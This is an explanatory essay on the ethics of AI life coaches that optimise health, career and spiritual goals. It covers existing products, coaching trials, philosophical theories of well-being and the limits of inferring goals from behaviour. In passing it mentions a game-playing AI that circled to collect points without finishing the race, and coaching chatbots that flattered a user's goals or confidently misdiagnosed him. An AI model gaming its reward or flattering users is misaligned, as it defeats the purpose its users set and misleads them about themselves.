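# Ethical concerns about AI coaches that optimise a person's longevity, success and enlightenment

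## What AI life coaches are and what they optimise

An AI life coach is a computer program that advises, prompts or plans for one person over time to advance that person's goals. The goals may be modest, such as running five kilometres without stopping, or ambitious, such as a longer life, success at work or spiritual awakening. Many of these programs now run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, so users can talk to them.

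The idea of an AI life coach comes from human coaching. *Comparing artificial intelligence and human coaching goal attainment efficacy* (Terblanche, Molyn and colleagues, 2022) defines coaching as a structured one-on-one conversation that aims at lasting change for the client. Coach and client agree on goals, make a plan, check progress and revise the goals or the plan when something isn't working. Coaching is unregulated, so a coach may hold a postgraduate degree or have no training. It is also expensive and unevenly spread. An organisational coach in Africa charges around $100 a session, and fewer than 2,000 of the more than 40,000 coaches registered with the International Coaching Federation are there. Much of the appeal of an AI coach is that it is cheaper and available at any hour.

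A search tool answers a question and the exchange ends, whereas a coach keeps track of a person's goal and returns to it in later sessions. Therapists treat distress or disorder, usually under a licence, while coaches work with people who are more or less well and want something more. People use companion chatbots for company. These roles differ more in purpose than in software, and one general chatbot can serve all of them in a single evening.

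Philosophers mostly discuss AI life coaches under the wider heading of AI assistants. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel et al., 2024) defines an advanced AI assistant as an artificial agent with a natural language interface, whose function is to plan and carry out sequences of actions on the user's behalf, in one or more domains and in line with the user's expectations. An AI coach that books a blood test meets this definition more fully than one that only suggests it. Under this definition, the assistant could be a separate agent to which the user delegates tasks, or part of the user's extended mind, an outside module that does some of the remembering and inferring. The definition also relies on the user's expectations, and *Is Meaningful Human Control Over Personalised AI Assistants Possible?* (Kuilman, Nyholm et al., 2025) raises the problem of how anyone can know what these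 are.

### What exists in late 2026

The largest example is Health in ChatGPT, a feature inside a general chatbot that OpenAI opened to adults in the United States in July 2026. Users can connect their medical records and the data from their phones and watches, and with their permission ChatGPT draws on their medications, lab results, sleep and activity. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 300 million people bring health questions to ChatGPT each week. The figure was 230 million in January, when the company announced a first version in *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026). That version kept health in a separate space, but more than 70% of early users' health conversations took place outside it. So the July version can also use health data in other conversations, such as applying a dietary restriction when the user asks about restaurants. OpenAI presents the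 feature as support for medical care, not a replacement. The trade publication Fierce Healthcare, in *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*, describes the aim as a shift from answering health questions to being a "personalized health companion".

Apple followed on 15 November with a research app, the Apple Health AI Usage Study. According to ABC News' *Apple launches an AI health chatbot as part of a research study* (2026), the app bases its answers on medical research, which it gets through OpenEvidence, a tool for doctors, and on the user's heart rate, sleep or blood test data if the user agrees to share it. Apple wants to learn whether people trust and understand the answers, and whether the answers help them deal with their doctors.

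Spiritual guidance is a smaller and more unusual market. Digital Deepak is a chatbot built from ninety-five books and decades of talks by the self-help author Deepak Chopra. It takes questions about purpose and fear for 50 cents per half-hour session or $10 a month, according to Religion News Service's *How Deepak Chopra's AI spirituality is hijacking spiritual hunger*. WCCB Charlotte's *Need spiritual guidance?* describes several such products, including an app from the Indian guru Sadhguru with an AI feature that draws on his teachings. The company Just Like Me charges $1.99 a minute for video calls with an AI-generated Jesus that remembers previous conversations, according to The Star's *From 'BuddhaBot' to US$1.99 chats with AI Jesus* (2026).

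Many people ask a general-purpose chatbot what to do instead of using a specialised coaching product. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) analysed a random sample of a million conversations from March and April 2026. In roughly 6% of them, the user wanted advice on a personal decision, not just information. Of these conversations, 27% were about health and wellness, 26% about careers, 12% about relationships and 11% about personal finance. Spirituality and personal development were two of the five categories that made up the remaining quarter. These proportions are rough, because an automated classifier sorted the conversations and Claude's users are not a sample of the public. Nearly all Americans who use chatbots for health find the information helpful, according to Yam's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026). The UK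 AI Security Institute found in a trial that people also tend to act on chatbots' advice.

### The loop

Mara, a hypothetical 41-year-old user, tells her AI coach that she wants to live to 95, become a partner in her firm, and "wake up" spiritually.

The coach starts with what Mara types, what her watch records, her calendar and last spring's cholesterol result. The system uses these to build a model of her, which is a set of estimates about what she is like and how she will respond. It may estimate, for example, that she sleeps badly before deadlines and skips exercise on Thursdays. The model may also contain goals that Mara never stated, which the system has attributed to her based on her behaviour.

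The next part is the objective, the quantity that developers train the system, or someone instructs it, to increase. The objective and the model together produce a recommendation or an action. For example, OpenAI's launch page shows a recommendation for a brisk 25-minute walk after dinner, based on the user's recent activity and a missed workout. Feedback follows, such as whether Mara takes the walk, whether her resting heart rate changes, and whether she taps a thumbs-up. Apple's study app collects ratings of its answers in this last way. If the coach takes in the feedback as new data, the loop begins again.

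To optimise is to choose, out of the options available, the one with the highest expected score on the objective. If $J$ is the objective, $D$ the data about Mara and $a$ any action open to the coach, the ideal optimiser picks

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \; E[J \mid a, D]$$

that is, the action after which $J$ should come out highest on average, given what the system has on her. A language model doesn't work through this sum each time it replies. Its developers have trained it on many examples so that replies which score well become more likely, which pushes in the same direction less exactly.

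The choice of objective matters because anything left out of $J$ has no weight unless it affects $J$. If the objective is Mara's average hours of sleep, advising her to leave her sister's birthday party at nine is correct by that measure, because the objective doesn't include the party. A real coach also has more than one objective. The developer has already trained the underlying model towards some standard of a good answer, which Mara can't read, and her own instructions are added to that.

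The system also needs an objective it can measure, but people seldom want the measurable thing for itself. Designers therefore use a proxy, which is a measurable quantity that stands in for what matters. Resting heart rate can stand in for health, for example, or salary for success. A proxy is useful as long as it rises and falls with the thing it represents.

Each of Mara's three goals poses a different problem for this arrangement. Living to 95 is measurable, but the result is 54 years away, so the coach has to use another measure in the meantime. Making partner depends on how Mara compares with her colleagues, because other people award a limited number of places, and if she gets one, a colleague may miss out. Waking up would change Mara herself, so by the time she judges whether the coaching worked, she may no longer want what she asked for.

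### Whose idea of Mara?

Someone or something has to decide what an AI life coach optimises. The technology writer Kevin Kelly addresses this indirectly in *Quiet, My Exoself*, an essay on his blog The Technium. Kelly expects most people to carry an always-on AI that sees and remembers everything they do. He calls it an "exoself" because it would be neither quite the user nor quite somebody else. He imagines four stances a person might take towards it, which can overlap.

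The exoself might be a twin that thinks like its user and finishes her sentences. It might be a guardian or tutor, almost a parent, whose judgement she defers to. It might be a counsellor or assistant, more like hired help, that is close at hand but keeps a boundary and leaves her clearly in charge. Or it might be a hero or friend that models the person she would like to be.

Kelly's essay describes relationships and is a forecast without data, but each stance implies an objective. A twin acts as Mara would, which includes staying up until 2 a.m. over a contract. A guardian tells her to go to bed. A counsellor only reminds her that she asked for help with her sleep. A hero acts as the person she hopes to become would act, though for her spiritual goal nobody, including Mara, can yet say much about who that person is. The same data and stated goals could therefore produce four different coaches,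 and Mara may not be able to tell from a product's marketing which one she has bought.

### Can an AI coach at all?

Some coaches think that AI cannot coach at all. Tatiana Bachkirova (2024), in *Why Coaching Needs Real Intelligence, Not Artificial Intelligence*, argues that coaching in organisations is a joint inquiry between persons and that an AI cannot be one of the parties. Bachkirova gives three reasons. First, human coaches take in a client's situation as a whole, physically sensing tone and pace before they analyse details. Second, they grasp meaning, which has less to do with solving problems than with deciding which problems are worth solving and what to give up to solve them. Third, they offer real dialogue, in which one person's thought develops in response to another's, whereas an AI only imitates this. Bachkirova and a co-author had earlier proposed six essential characteristics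 of organisational coaching and concluded that stand-alone AI has none of them. Bachkirova prefers to call the practice "digitally assisted self-coaching" and grants that it may be useful in the way a reflective diary is.

Some of the supporting evidence is out of date. Bachkirova cites the philosopher Luciano Floridi for the claim that AI can't solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out bots, but now it can. Such advances don't affect the core of the argument, which is about what coaching is. If coaching is by definition something that two people do together, then no chatbot coaches, however good it gets. This definition doesn't tell us whether a chatbot can help Mara get what she is after, but there are trials on that question.

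Terblanche and colleagues tested Vici, a simple chatbot with a scripted conversation, on students at a British business school for ten months. In one kind of session, Vici asked students about the importance, feasibility and impact of a goal and helped them commit to actions. In the other, students reported their progress and what had got in the way. Every student in the trial, with or without Vici, named two goals and rated how far they had achieved each (0 to 100%) and how difficult it was (on a seven-point scale). The researchers multiplied the two ratings for each goal and averaged the two results.

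The average score of students coached by Vici rose from 26.1 to 41.1, while that of a control group rose from 27.2 to 35.0. In an earlier trial of the same design, the average for students with professional human coaches rose from 27.7 to 41.2. Stellenbosch Business School (2021) announced a 55% increase for Vici's students and 24% for the controls, but the averages in the published paper give slightly higher increases of about 58% and 29%. Terblanche and colleagues attributed the chatbot's result to its rigidity, since it always asked about progress and kept a record, which a human coach can forget to do.

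These results have several limitations. The comparison between Vici and the human coaches runs across two trials, two years apart. Of the 268 students who entered the Vici trial, 148 completed all eight surveys. Students who used Vici more gained more, but keener students presumably also chat more. The score is also a proxy, and a student who decides halfway through that the goal is harder than it looked gets a higher score without making any progress.

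*A randomised controlled comparison of the effectiveness of human and AI chatbot* (De Haan, Terblanche and Nowack, 2026) later compared the two kinds of coaching directly, and managers with human coaches reported more success than those with the chatbot. The study randomly assigned 114 managers, nearly all from one multinational education company, to four weekly hours with an accredited coach, weekly sessions with a chatbot that combined a script with generative AI, or a waiting list. After a month, managers with human coaches rated their success on their first goal at 65% on average, compared with 55% in the chatbot group and 50% on the waiting list. The difference between the chatbot group and the waiting list could easily be due to chance.

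Part of the trouble was that many managers made little use of the chatbot. Twelve of the 37 in the chatbot group never took it up, compared with one of the 38 who had a human coach, and sessions averaged 18 minutes although the researchers had asked for an hour. Among the 25 who did use the chatbot, the average was 60%. That is still not a statistically significant gain, but the group was small and de Haan and colleagues had sized the trial to detect a larger effect, so a moderate benefit remains possible. They suggest that a month may have been too short, that busy executives may be less inclined to use AI support, and that some managers may have felt they were missing out on a human coach. The trial also took place in May 2024, with language models much weaker than those of late 2026.

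The trials make it fairly likely that a chatbot can help some people towards goals they have written down, by their own account and if they keep using it. They don't address Bachkirova's other worry, that coaching will shrink to an exchange of information in pursuit of mechanically defined goals, with little attention to values and meaning. In both trials the researchers scored progress towards whatever goals people had named at the start. Among the students, 60% of those goals were concrete and measurable, such as an overall mark of 75% for the year. Mara's partnership would fit this description much better than her awakening.

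## Stated goals, inferred goals and a person's good

The chatbots in the trials served the goals people had written down. Mara's coach could instead follow her orders exactly, go by what she does, estimate what she would want if she knew more, or aim at what is good for her whether she wants it or not. These approaches often lead to the same advice, but they may differ on her partnership.

Suppose Mara has told the coach she wants to make partner within three years. Her calendar shows that she has turned down most client dinners this year and spent the evenings teaching junior colleagues. She doesn't know that new partners at her firm must borrow a large sum to buy their share of it, or that most of them work weekends.

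The philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes six things an AI system could serve. Applied to Mara, they come out like this:

1. Instructions: the AI does exactly what the user tells it to do. If Mara asks for client dinners on all her free evenings, the coach books every one, including her sister's birthday.
2. Expressed intentions: the AI does what the user means. The coach leaves the birthday free and books the clients whose opinion counts with the existing partners.
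3. Revealed preferences: the AI does what the user's behaviour suggests she prefers. Going by the calendar, the coach treats teaching as what Mara wants and lets the partnership plan lapse.
4. Informed preferences: the AI does what the user would want if she were rational and informed. The coach estimates whether Mara would still want to be a partner if she knew about the loan and the weekends, and plans accordingly.
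5. Interest or well-being: the AI does what is objectively best for the user. The coach weighs sleep, money, friendship and achievement, and may steer Mara away from a partnership she would choose with her eyes open.
6. Values: the AI does what it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines that. The coach helps with the promotion but won't help Mara take credit for a colleague's work.

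A stated goal is a lasting intention that a person has expressed. The coach often infers the goals in its model of Mara from her revealed preferences. Informed preferences become reflective preferences when the person has had time to think them over.

Gabriel finds something wrong with nearly all of these. Literal obedience leads to failures like that of an AI trained to score points in a boat-racing game, which circled to collect them and never finished the race. Intentions can be misinformed or harmful. Revealed preferences have a deeper problem, even if a system could infer them accurately. People choose things that hurt them, through ignorance or addiction, and people with few opportunities learn to want less. If women rarely make partner at Mara's firm, she may have stopped going to the dinners because she no longer expected anything from them. A coach that took this for a lack of ambition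 would help keep her where she is. Informed preferences avoid some of these mistakes, but a fully informed person can still reason well towards an end that harms her.

Gabriel favours values because moral principles can combine the other targets. For example, a principle might let people direct their AI as they like so long as they don't harm others. That settles what the coach should refuse, but not what it should do for Mara within those limits. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel and Geoff Keeling propose more specifically that an assistant is aligned with its user when it benefits her, at her request and in the way she expects. They add the last two conditions because an assistant that worked out what people truly desire might leave them dependent on it and unsure whether they still ran their own lives. This definition is harder to apply to the loan. Mara would benefit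 from hearing about it but hasn't asked, though most people who take on a coach would presumably expect to be told.

### What is good for Mara?

A coach that aims at well-being needs a theory of it, and the well-being chapter of the same work describes three.

According to hedonism, a life goes well to the extent that pleasure outweighs pain, so making partner is good for Mara only if it makes her life more enjoyable or less painful. Critics reply that achievement seems to matter apart from the enjoyment it brings. Desire theories hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants. Some versions count only wants about the overall shape of her life, and some only the wants she would have after informed, unhurried thought. Desire theories have trouble explaining why a good surprise benefits someone who hadn't wanted it beforehand. According to objective list theories,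 certain things, such as knowledge and deep relationships, make a life better however the person feels about them. Someone has to write the list and decide what to do about a person who disagrees with it.

Gabriel thinks there is less disagreement here than it seems, since most people accept that health, shelter, education and relationships are part of a good life. This agreement helps to set a minimum, because a coach that got Mara down to three hours' sleep a night would be failing her on any plausible theory. It helps much less with the decision about the partnership, because most people value achievement, money, rest and friendship, and Mara has to give up some of one to get more of another. The well-being chapter suggests that an assistant could offer several plans with different trade-offs and let the user choose. It also recommends that developers be open about the conception of well-being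 they have built in.

### Taking Mara at her word

One reason to serve the stated goal is respect for the person. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* describes the intuition behind desire theories that we must not judge a person's life by ends completely alien to her own. A coach that replaced the partnership with "balance" because its developers value balance would be judging Mara's life by their ends.

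Inferred goals also make a coach harder to hold to account. Mara can read a goal she has written down, correct it, and complain if the coach works towards something else, but she may never see a goal the coach has inferred. "What Mara would really want" is also vague enough for a developer to add an aim of its own unnoticed, such as getting her to spend more time in the app.

Mara also has information the system lacks. She knows why she missed the dinners. A parent may be ill, or a client may make her uncomfortable. She also knows what she has promised people and how she feels about debt. Little of this is in her calendar or watch data.

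On the other hand, people's stated goals are often flawed. Mara's goal of becoming a partner is ill-informed, because nobody has told her about the loan. It may also be borrowed, if she wants to be a partner mainly because everyone who joined the firm with her did. Borrowing isn't always a defect, though. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that a parent's preferences depend on concern for a child's well-being, and that it would be odd to filter that out. Mara's goals also conflict, because weekend work cuts into the sleep and exercise she is counting on to reach 95, and she hasn't told the coach which should give way. Her goal of becoming a partner may also be out of date, if she formed it at 28 and hasn't reconsidered it since.

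These defects are easier to handle if goals are means to something else. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) notes that people often regard goals as strategies for pursuing a value. It defines values as criteria that people use in making choices and don't hold only for the sake of something further. If partnership is Mara's strategy for financial security, the loan is a serious objection to it. If she wants to run a team of her own, the loan may be worth taking on, or another job might do as well. The coach can find out by asking her. Each defect is a good reason to raise the matter with Mara, but justifying a coach that quietly serves a different goal takes a further argument, about paternalism.

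### What a better-informed Mara would want

Some philosophers think that a person's good is whatever a better-informed version of her would want for her. Such views are called ideal-adviser or full-information theories, and the best known is Peter Railton's, in *Moral Realism* (1986).

Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't realise that he is dehydrated, and the milk would make him worse. Now imagine Lonnie-Plus, who is Lonnie with complete and vivid knowledge of his body, his circumstances and his psychology, and with no faults in his reasoning about means and ends. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want clear fluids, so clear fluids are good for Lonnie. In general, if $A$ is a person and $A^+$ the idealised version,

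$$X \text{ is good for } A \iff A^+ \text{ would want } A \text{ to want } X \text{ if } A^+ \text{ were in } A\text{'s place.}$$

The question has to be what $A^+$ would want for $A$, because the two have different needs. $A^+$ has no use for more information, for instance, and $A$ may need it badly. Railton adds that the facts about Lonnie's body and situation, not the adviser's wish, make the fluids good. Those facts also explain the wish.

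This idea is attractive for AI coaching because a system with Mara's financial and sleep records and the experiences of a thousand law and accounting partners looks like an early version of Mara-Plus. A commenter on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes how this might work. (CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is a proposal that a powerful AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought longer.) The system models how the person makes decisions, separates what she ultimately values from what she believes about the world, replaces her beliefs with more accurate ones and runs the model again. If she is about to drink a glass of bleach because she thinks it is water, the system gives her water instead.

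Connie Rosati's *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) contains two objections, which Norlin (1995) sets out in a review. The first is that the adviser may be a stranger to the real person, because understanding every option fully requires emotional capacities that the person may lack. Suppose a woman freely points out her friends' faults. Her adviser would have to feel how much this hurts them, but if she has little empathy herself, she may not care about the adviser's wishes. Rosati holds that a person's good must connect with something she cares about, which it does not in this case.

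Rosati's second objection is that such an adviser may not exist. Unlike choosing between two flavours of ice cream, choosing between a life of close attention to other people and a life of determined obliviousness means developing some sensibilities and losing others. An adviser who could fully appreciate both lives would have to be so changeable that they had no settled character from which to prefer either. Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that this adviser is hard to imagine, not that one is impossible. Norlin also points out that the objections apply only if "full information" means everything there is to know. If it means everything the person herself could take in, Rosati might accept the theory.

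David Sobel raised related doubts in 1994, and the LessWrong discussion takes up several of them. An idealised Mara who learned about her possible lives in one order might disagree with one who learned about them in another, and it isn't clear which has authority. The idealised Mara might also be so used to perfection that she thought the ordinary Mara better off dead. One commenter replies that she would more likely want to raise the ordinary Mara to her own level. Another attributes the verdict to a known human tendency to feel losses more strongly than equal gains, and proposes removing that tendency from the model. That may well work, but it requires somebody to decide which of Mara's ways of valuing things are errors.

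Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, raises the problem of authority with the example of David, who is miserable abroad and doesn't know there is a music festival near his flat. With full information, David would become a music lover and would want his ordinary self to go. But the ordinary David may feel nothing for music, so it's unclear why the music lover's enthusiasm gives him a reason to go. Railton could answer that $A^+$ takes account of how little the actual David would enjoy it. Still, Mara's third goal raises a similar worry, because an awakened Mara might be very glad of ten years' meditation that she had to do before she was awakened.

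Sobel has also defended idealising against David Enoch, who asked why anyone who thinks desires make things good should prefer informed desires to actual ones. Checking that a watch works makes sense because the correct time doesn't depend on the watch. Enoch argues that if desires create the facts about what is good, a corrected desire has nothing comparable to get right. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) answers that information shows a person what an option would really be like. Rinsing your mouth between flavours is a better way to find out which ice cream you like best, because you then judge the ice cream and not the toothpaste, and you can see this without knowing the right answer in advance.

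This defence is convincing, and it supports a modest kind of idealising. The coach can tell Mara about the loan, suggest that she talk to three recent partners, and ask her again in a month. Railton's view is most plausible for small steps like these, because we often know how someone's wants would change if she learned one particular fact. Lonnie, for example, would no longer want the milk if he heard what it would do to him. It's much riskier for a coach to predict what Mara would want if she knew everything and then act on that prediction, because Mara can't check it, and if she objects, the coach can attribute her objection to her not being Mara-Plus.

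### Preferences and the reasons behind them

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raise a more basic objection, which applies to informed preferences as well as revealed ones. A preference ranks one option above another but doesn't include the reason for the ranking. Mara may prefer partnership to her present job because of the money, the independence or her father's opinion, and these reasons lead to different advice when something new comes up, such as an offer from a smaller firm. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore argue that preferences aren't basic. People construct them from reasons and from values such as honesty, beauty or health, which both describe a thing and judge it.

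They suggest modelling a decision in three stages. First, the person evaluates each option separately against each relevant value. Then she commensurates, which means weighing the values against one another to rank the options overall, as far as she can. Finally, she decides. A system that records only the decision lacks most of the information that went into it.

The second stage can fail. Suppose Mara compares partnership with a teaching post and can't say that either is better. They might be exactly equal, but there is a simple check. If they were equal, a slightly higher salary for the teaching post should make it the better option. If she is still torn after the rise, the two were never equal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a preferential gap. An optimiser that gives each option a single score $U$ can't represent it, because for any two numbers

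$$U(\text{partner}) > U(\text{teacher}), \quad U(\text{partner}) < U(\text{teacher}) \quad \text{or} \quad U(\text{partner}) = U(\text{teacher}).$$

A coach built on such scores will always rate one option higher or rate them equal, even when Mara neither prefers one nor considers them equally good. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments in which people's preferences have gaps of this kind.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept a single score as a fair summary when people are willing to trade one thing for another, as they usually are with price and quality when buying groceries, or time and comfort when planning a trip. By that standard, a coach can reasonably optimise Mara's running schedule. But when she faces a hard choice between different ways of life, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a good assistant should help her understand the choice and stay neutral about which option is best.

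Later work has taken up the criticism. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) argues that preferences mix values indiscriminately with other signals, and *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) objects that current training methods treat people's preferences as all alike and unchanging. A detailed enough list of Mara's preferences may in principle cover every new offer and so contain her reasons implicitly, as a defender of preferences could argue, but the list would be endless and nobody has it. It's quicker to ask her for her reasons. Language models are fairly well suited to this, since they have picked up from human writing how people use words like "honest" and "worthwhile", as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note.

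### A test on one person's goals

In April 2026, Jonah Wilberg, who has a PhD in philosophy, tested how well AI systems discuss a person's goals. He wrote a short document about his situation and his five main life goals, with a sentence or two on each, and gave it to eight tools and models. He asked them to improve the goals themselves, rather than help him reach them, and scored each response from −5 to +5 by how much insight it seemed to offer.

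Auren, a commercial coaching product, told him that he had spread himself too thin by pursuing too many goals, without checking whether the goals had something in common or conflicted. Wilberg gave it −2 because a confident diagnosis based on so little evidence could leave a person understanding himself less well. Sybil, a spiritual guide, made the opposite mistake. It complimented him on his goals and gave practical tips for achieving each one, and it scored 0. A third product, Wisethinking, asked pointed questions about each goal and scored 1. Among the general models, GPT-5.3 scored 0 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 1, or 2 when instructed to act as a gifted teacher of wisdom.

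The best and joint worst results both involved Aiden Cinnamon Tea, a retired chatbot that users can recreate by loading a long document of instructions into another model. With these instructions, the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 told Wilberg that his goals were a defence against grief and that he must be feeling rage about something, and advised him to stop setting goals for six months. He scored this −2 as well. Claude later pointed out to him that such a diagnosis can't be disproved, because any disagreement counts as more evidence of defensiveness. Mara would be in the same position with a coach that claimed to speak for Mara-Plus.

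Claude Sonnet 4.6 at first refused the instructions as self-contradictory, then agreed to play the role and gradually slipped out of character. It pointed out a pattern of restless exploration in Wilberg's life that he recognised but had never put into words, then questioned him about his wish for recognition. He scored this 4 and compared it with his most useful conversations with human therapists and coaches. It still seemed important to him weeks later.

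A general model with custom instructions did best, but the instructions can't be the whole explanation, because nearly the same ones had produced one of the worst answers from its predecessor. Wilberg also tried some stronger models at a reader's suggestion, and GPT-5.3 in its slower "thinking" mode went up to 3.

A test like this can show that at least one product diagnosed a man from about a page of text, at least one praised his goals without examining them, and at least one model helped him see his goals differently. It can't show how often any of this happens, or which product is best. Wilberg knew which tool he was scoring, and the winning response came from a long conversation, while some of the others were single replies. His scores measure how the advice struck him, and an insight can feel true without being true. He was also looking for a challenge, and someone content with her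 goals might have found Sybil the most useful. Wilberg would like to see the experiment repeated with many more people and several prompts for each model. It would also help if participants didn't know which tool had answered and were asked a year later what they had done with the advice.

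## Why goals cannot simply be read off behaviour

Wilberg wrote his goals down before he tested anything. A coach with access to Mara's phone and calendar could also try to work out goals she has never written down. This could help, since people leave things out and don't always know what they want. But the same behaviour fits very different goals, as Armstrong and Mindermann proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), and collecting more data doesn't solve the problem.

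### How a system infers goals

The best-known technique for inferring goals from behaviour is inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and the system learns to act in ways that score well. The inverse version starts with someone's behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it. Engineers often prefer this to copying the behaviour, because a system with a good estimate of a person's goals can pursue them better than she does, or act for her in situations where nobody has observed her.

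The search needs an assumption about how well people pursue what they want. One popular assumption is that they mostly choose the better option and sometimes slip at random, less often when more is at stake. If $V(a)$ is the value of option $a$ to the person, the chance that she picks it is

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\beta V(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta V(b)}}$$

where $b$ runs over all her options and $\beta$ is a positive number, larger for people who slip less.

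Suppose Mara tells her coach that she wants more sleep, but her phone shows that she scrolled past midnight on 20 of the last 30 nights. She scrolled twice as often as she went to bed on time, so

$$e^{\beta\,(V(\text{scroll}) - V(\text{sleep}))} = \frac{20}{10} = 2, \qquad V(\text{scroll}) - V(\text{sleep}) = \frac{\ln 2}{\beta} \approx \frac{0.69}{\beta}.$$

The difference is positive whatever $\beta$ is, so the method ranks scrolling above sleep. It has to, because under this assumption nobody picks the worse of two options most of the time. Real people do make the same mistake repeatedly, and Armstrong and Mindermann note that this distorts the inference. Some researchers have therefore built biases into the calculation, such as a tendency to overvalue the present, and estimated them together with the person's goals.

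Language models can also infer goals from behaviour, though less formally. They can process a person's messages, calendar and screen and produce a description of what she seems to want, such as "Mara uses her phone to put off sleep when she is worried about work". There is no formula to inspect, but the description contains the same kind of judgement, because it treats sleep as Mara's goal and her phone use as a lapse.

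### Four accounts of the same month

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person with two components. The reward function $R$ covers what she wants, and the planner $p$ covers how she turns wants into actions, with all her biases and weaknesses. Together they produce her policy $\pi$, a complete description of what she would do in every situation:

$$p(R) = \pi.$$

A system can observe only $\pi$. Armstrong and Mindermann generously assume that it knows $\pi$ perfectly, and ask whether it could then recover $R$. Here are four ways to split up Mara's month.

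| What Mara values | How she acts on it | Late nights in 30 | What a coach would do for her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrolling more than sleep on 20 nights, sleep more on the other 10 | She picks what she values more | 20 | Find her better things to read |
| Sleep, every night | Her self-control fails on 20 nights | 20 | Offer to lock the phone at 11 |
| Nothing at all | She follows a fixed routine | 20 | Nothing |
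| Sleep more than scrolling on those 20 nights, scrolling more on the other 10 | She picks what she values less | 20 | Reverse everything she does |

All four predict the same nights, so another 300 nights in the same proportions wouldn't decide between them. Armstrong and Mindermann prove in one line that any goal fits any behaviour if the planner is strange enough. The stakes are high because, whatever plan a system follows, there is some goal, consistent with everything it has observed, for which the plan does at least half as badly as the worst possible mistake.

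The same behaviour can fit opposite goals even when the person is acting reasonably. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which only four tens can beat, and she stays in the hand. Perhaps she wants the money and thinks four tens are unlikely. Or perhaps she is attracted to Bob, wants to flatter him by losing, and takes his confident play as a sign that he has the tens. Staying in is reasonable on either account, given what she believes about Bob's cards, so it doesn't show whether she is trying to win or lose.

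Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation, does not rule out the two silly accounts of Mara. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates an explanation, and the programs for the silly accounts are very short. "She wants nothing and follows her routine" requires little more than a description of the routine. Reversing both the goals and the planner adds only a couple of minus signs, so every sensible account has an opposite that is about equally simple.

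The self-control account needs more information because it must also specify which choices were mistakes and how large those mistakes were. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect was larger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's preferences would have to separate her taste for chocolate from the effect of the number, but the price she pays doesn't show how much each contributed.

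This last part of the argument is weaker than the rest. Armstrong and Mindermann offer it as a conjecture, supported by the complexity of human biases and by the failure of philosophers and economists to find a simple recipe. It may also prove too much. Someone could "explain" the whole history of the universe with an empty starting point and a single law that lists every event, yet physicists still make a lot of progress by preferring simple laws. So the true account of Mara might be the simplest after all. But nobody can search all possible programs, and a coach that has to decide what to do about her phone this week needs some assumption that her behaviour doesn't provide.

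### What breaks the tie

Suppose Mara buys a box that locks her phone away until morning. The purchase is one more piece of behaviour, so the proof applies to it as well. It supports the self-control account only if buying the box shows what she wants and scrolling shows her weakness. Someone could instead hold that she really wants to enjoy her phone at midnight, and that she bought the box in a fit of guilt after reading an article about sleep.

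Armstrong and Mindermann use the term "normative assumptions" for what is missing, namely beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. For instance, a coach might assume that what Mara says when rested counts for more than what she does when tired, or that regret the next morning is a sign of a mistake. People constantly rely on such assumptions, and often share them. If Mara's friends saw how she spent the month, most would say that she needs help putting the phone down.

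Developers supply some of these assumptions when they choose a method, such as the formula that ranked scrolling above sleep. Language models presumably learn many more from human writing, so their guesses will often resemble the friends' guesses. Mara can also supply them, by telling the coach to give what she says at breakfast more weight than her scrolling at midnight.

None of these sources is neutral. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a comparison in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, so a model trained mostly on one culture's explanations may misinterpret the behaviour of a user from another. Even people's judgements of their own values shift with the order of the questions. Still, Mara can at least see and revise her own assumptions, as she can her stated goals.

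Economists face the same choice. Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, write the error in a decision as

$$\varepsilon = D - D^*$$

where $D$ is what a person chooses and $D^*$ is her reflective preference, given the information she could feasibly have had. If Mara puts her phone down at 00:45 and would on careful thought have chosen 23:00, her error is an hour and three quarters. Anyone who relies on revealed preferences assumes that $\varepsilon$ is close to zero. Designers of recommender systems, which suggest what similar people have chosen, assume that it averages out to zero among people like her. And anyone who pushes the whole population towards an earlier bedtime assumes that everybody errs in the same direction.

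Ludwig and colleagues want algorithms that allow for both mistakes and differences between people. They propose $D^*$ as the target and suggest checking progress towards it by giving a small random sample of users further information and suggestions, then seeing who changes their mind. People who have already reached their considered judgement should change less. The test would be useful but imperfect, because a person can also hold firm out of stubbornness or give way because the suggestion was persuasive.

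### When engagement rises and value falls

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) works out the consequences of one normative assumption. It starts with a party guest who has eaten almost a whole bowl of potato chips without noticing. A host who goes by behaviour refills the bowl, but the guest may be hoping the host will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, the guest might have welcomed the refill.

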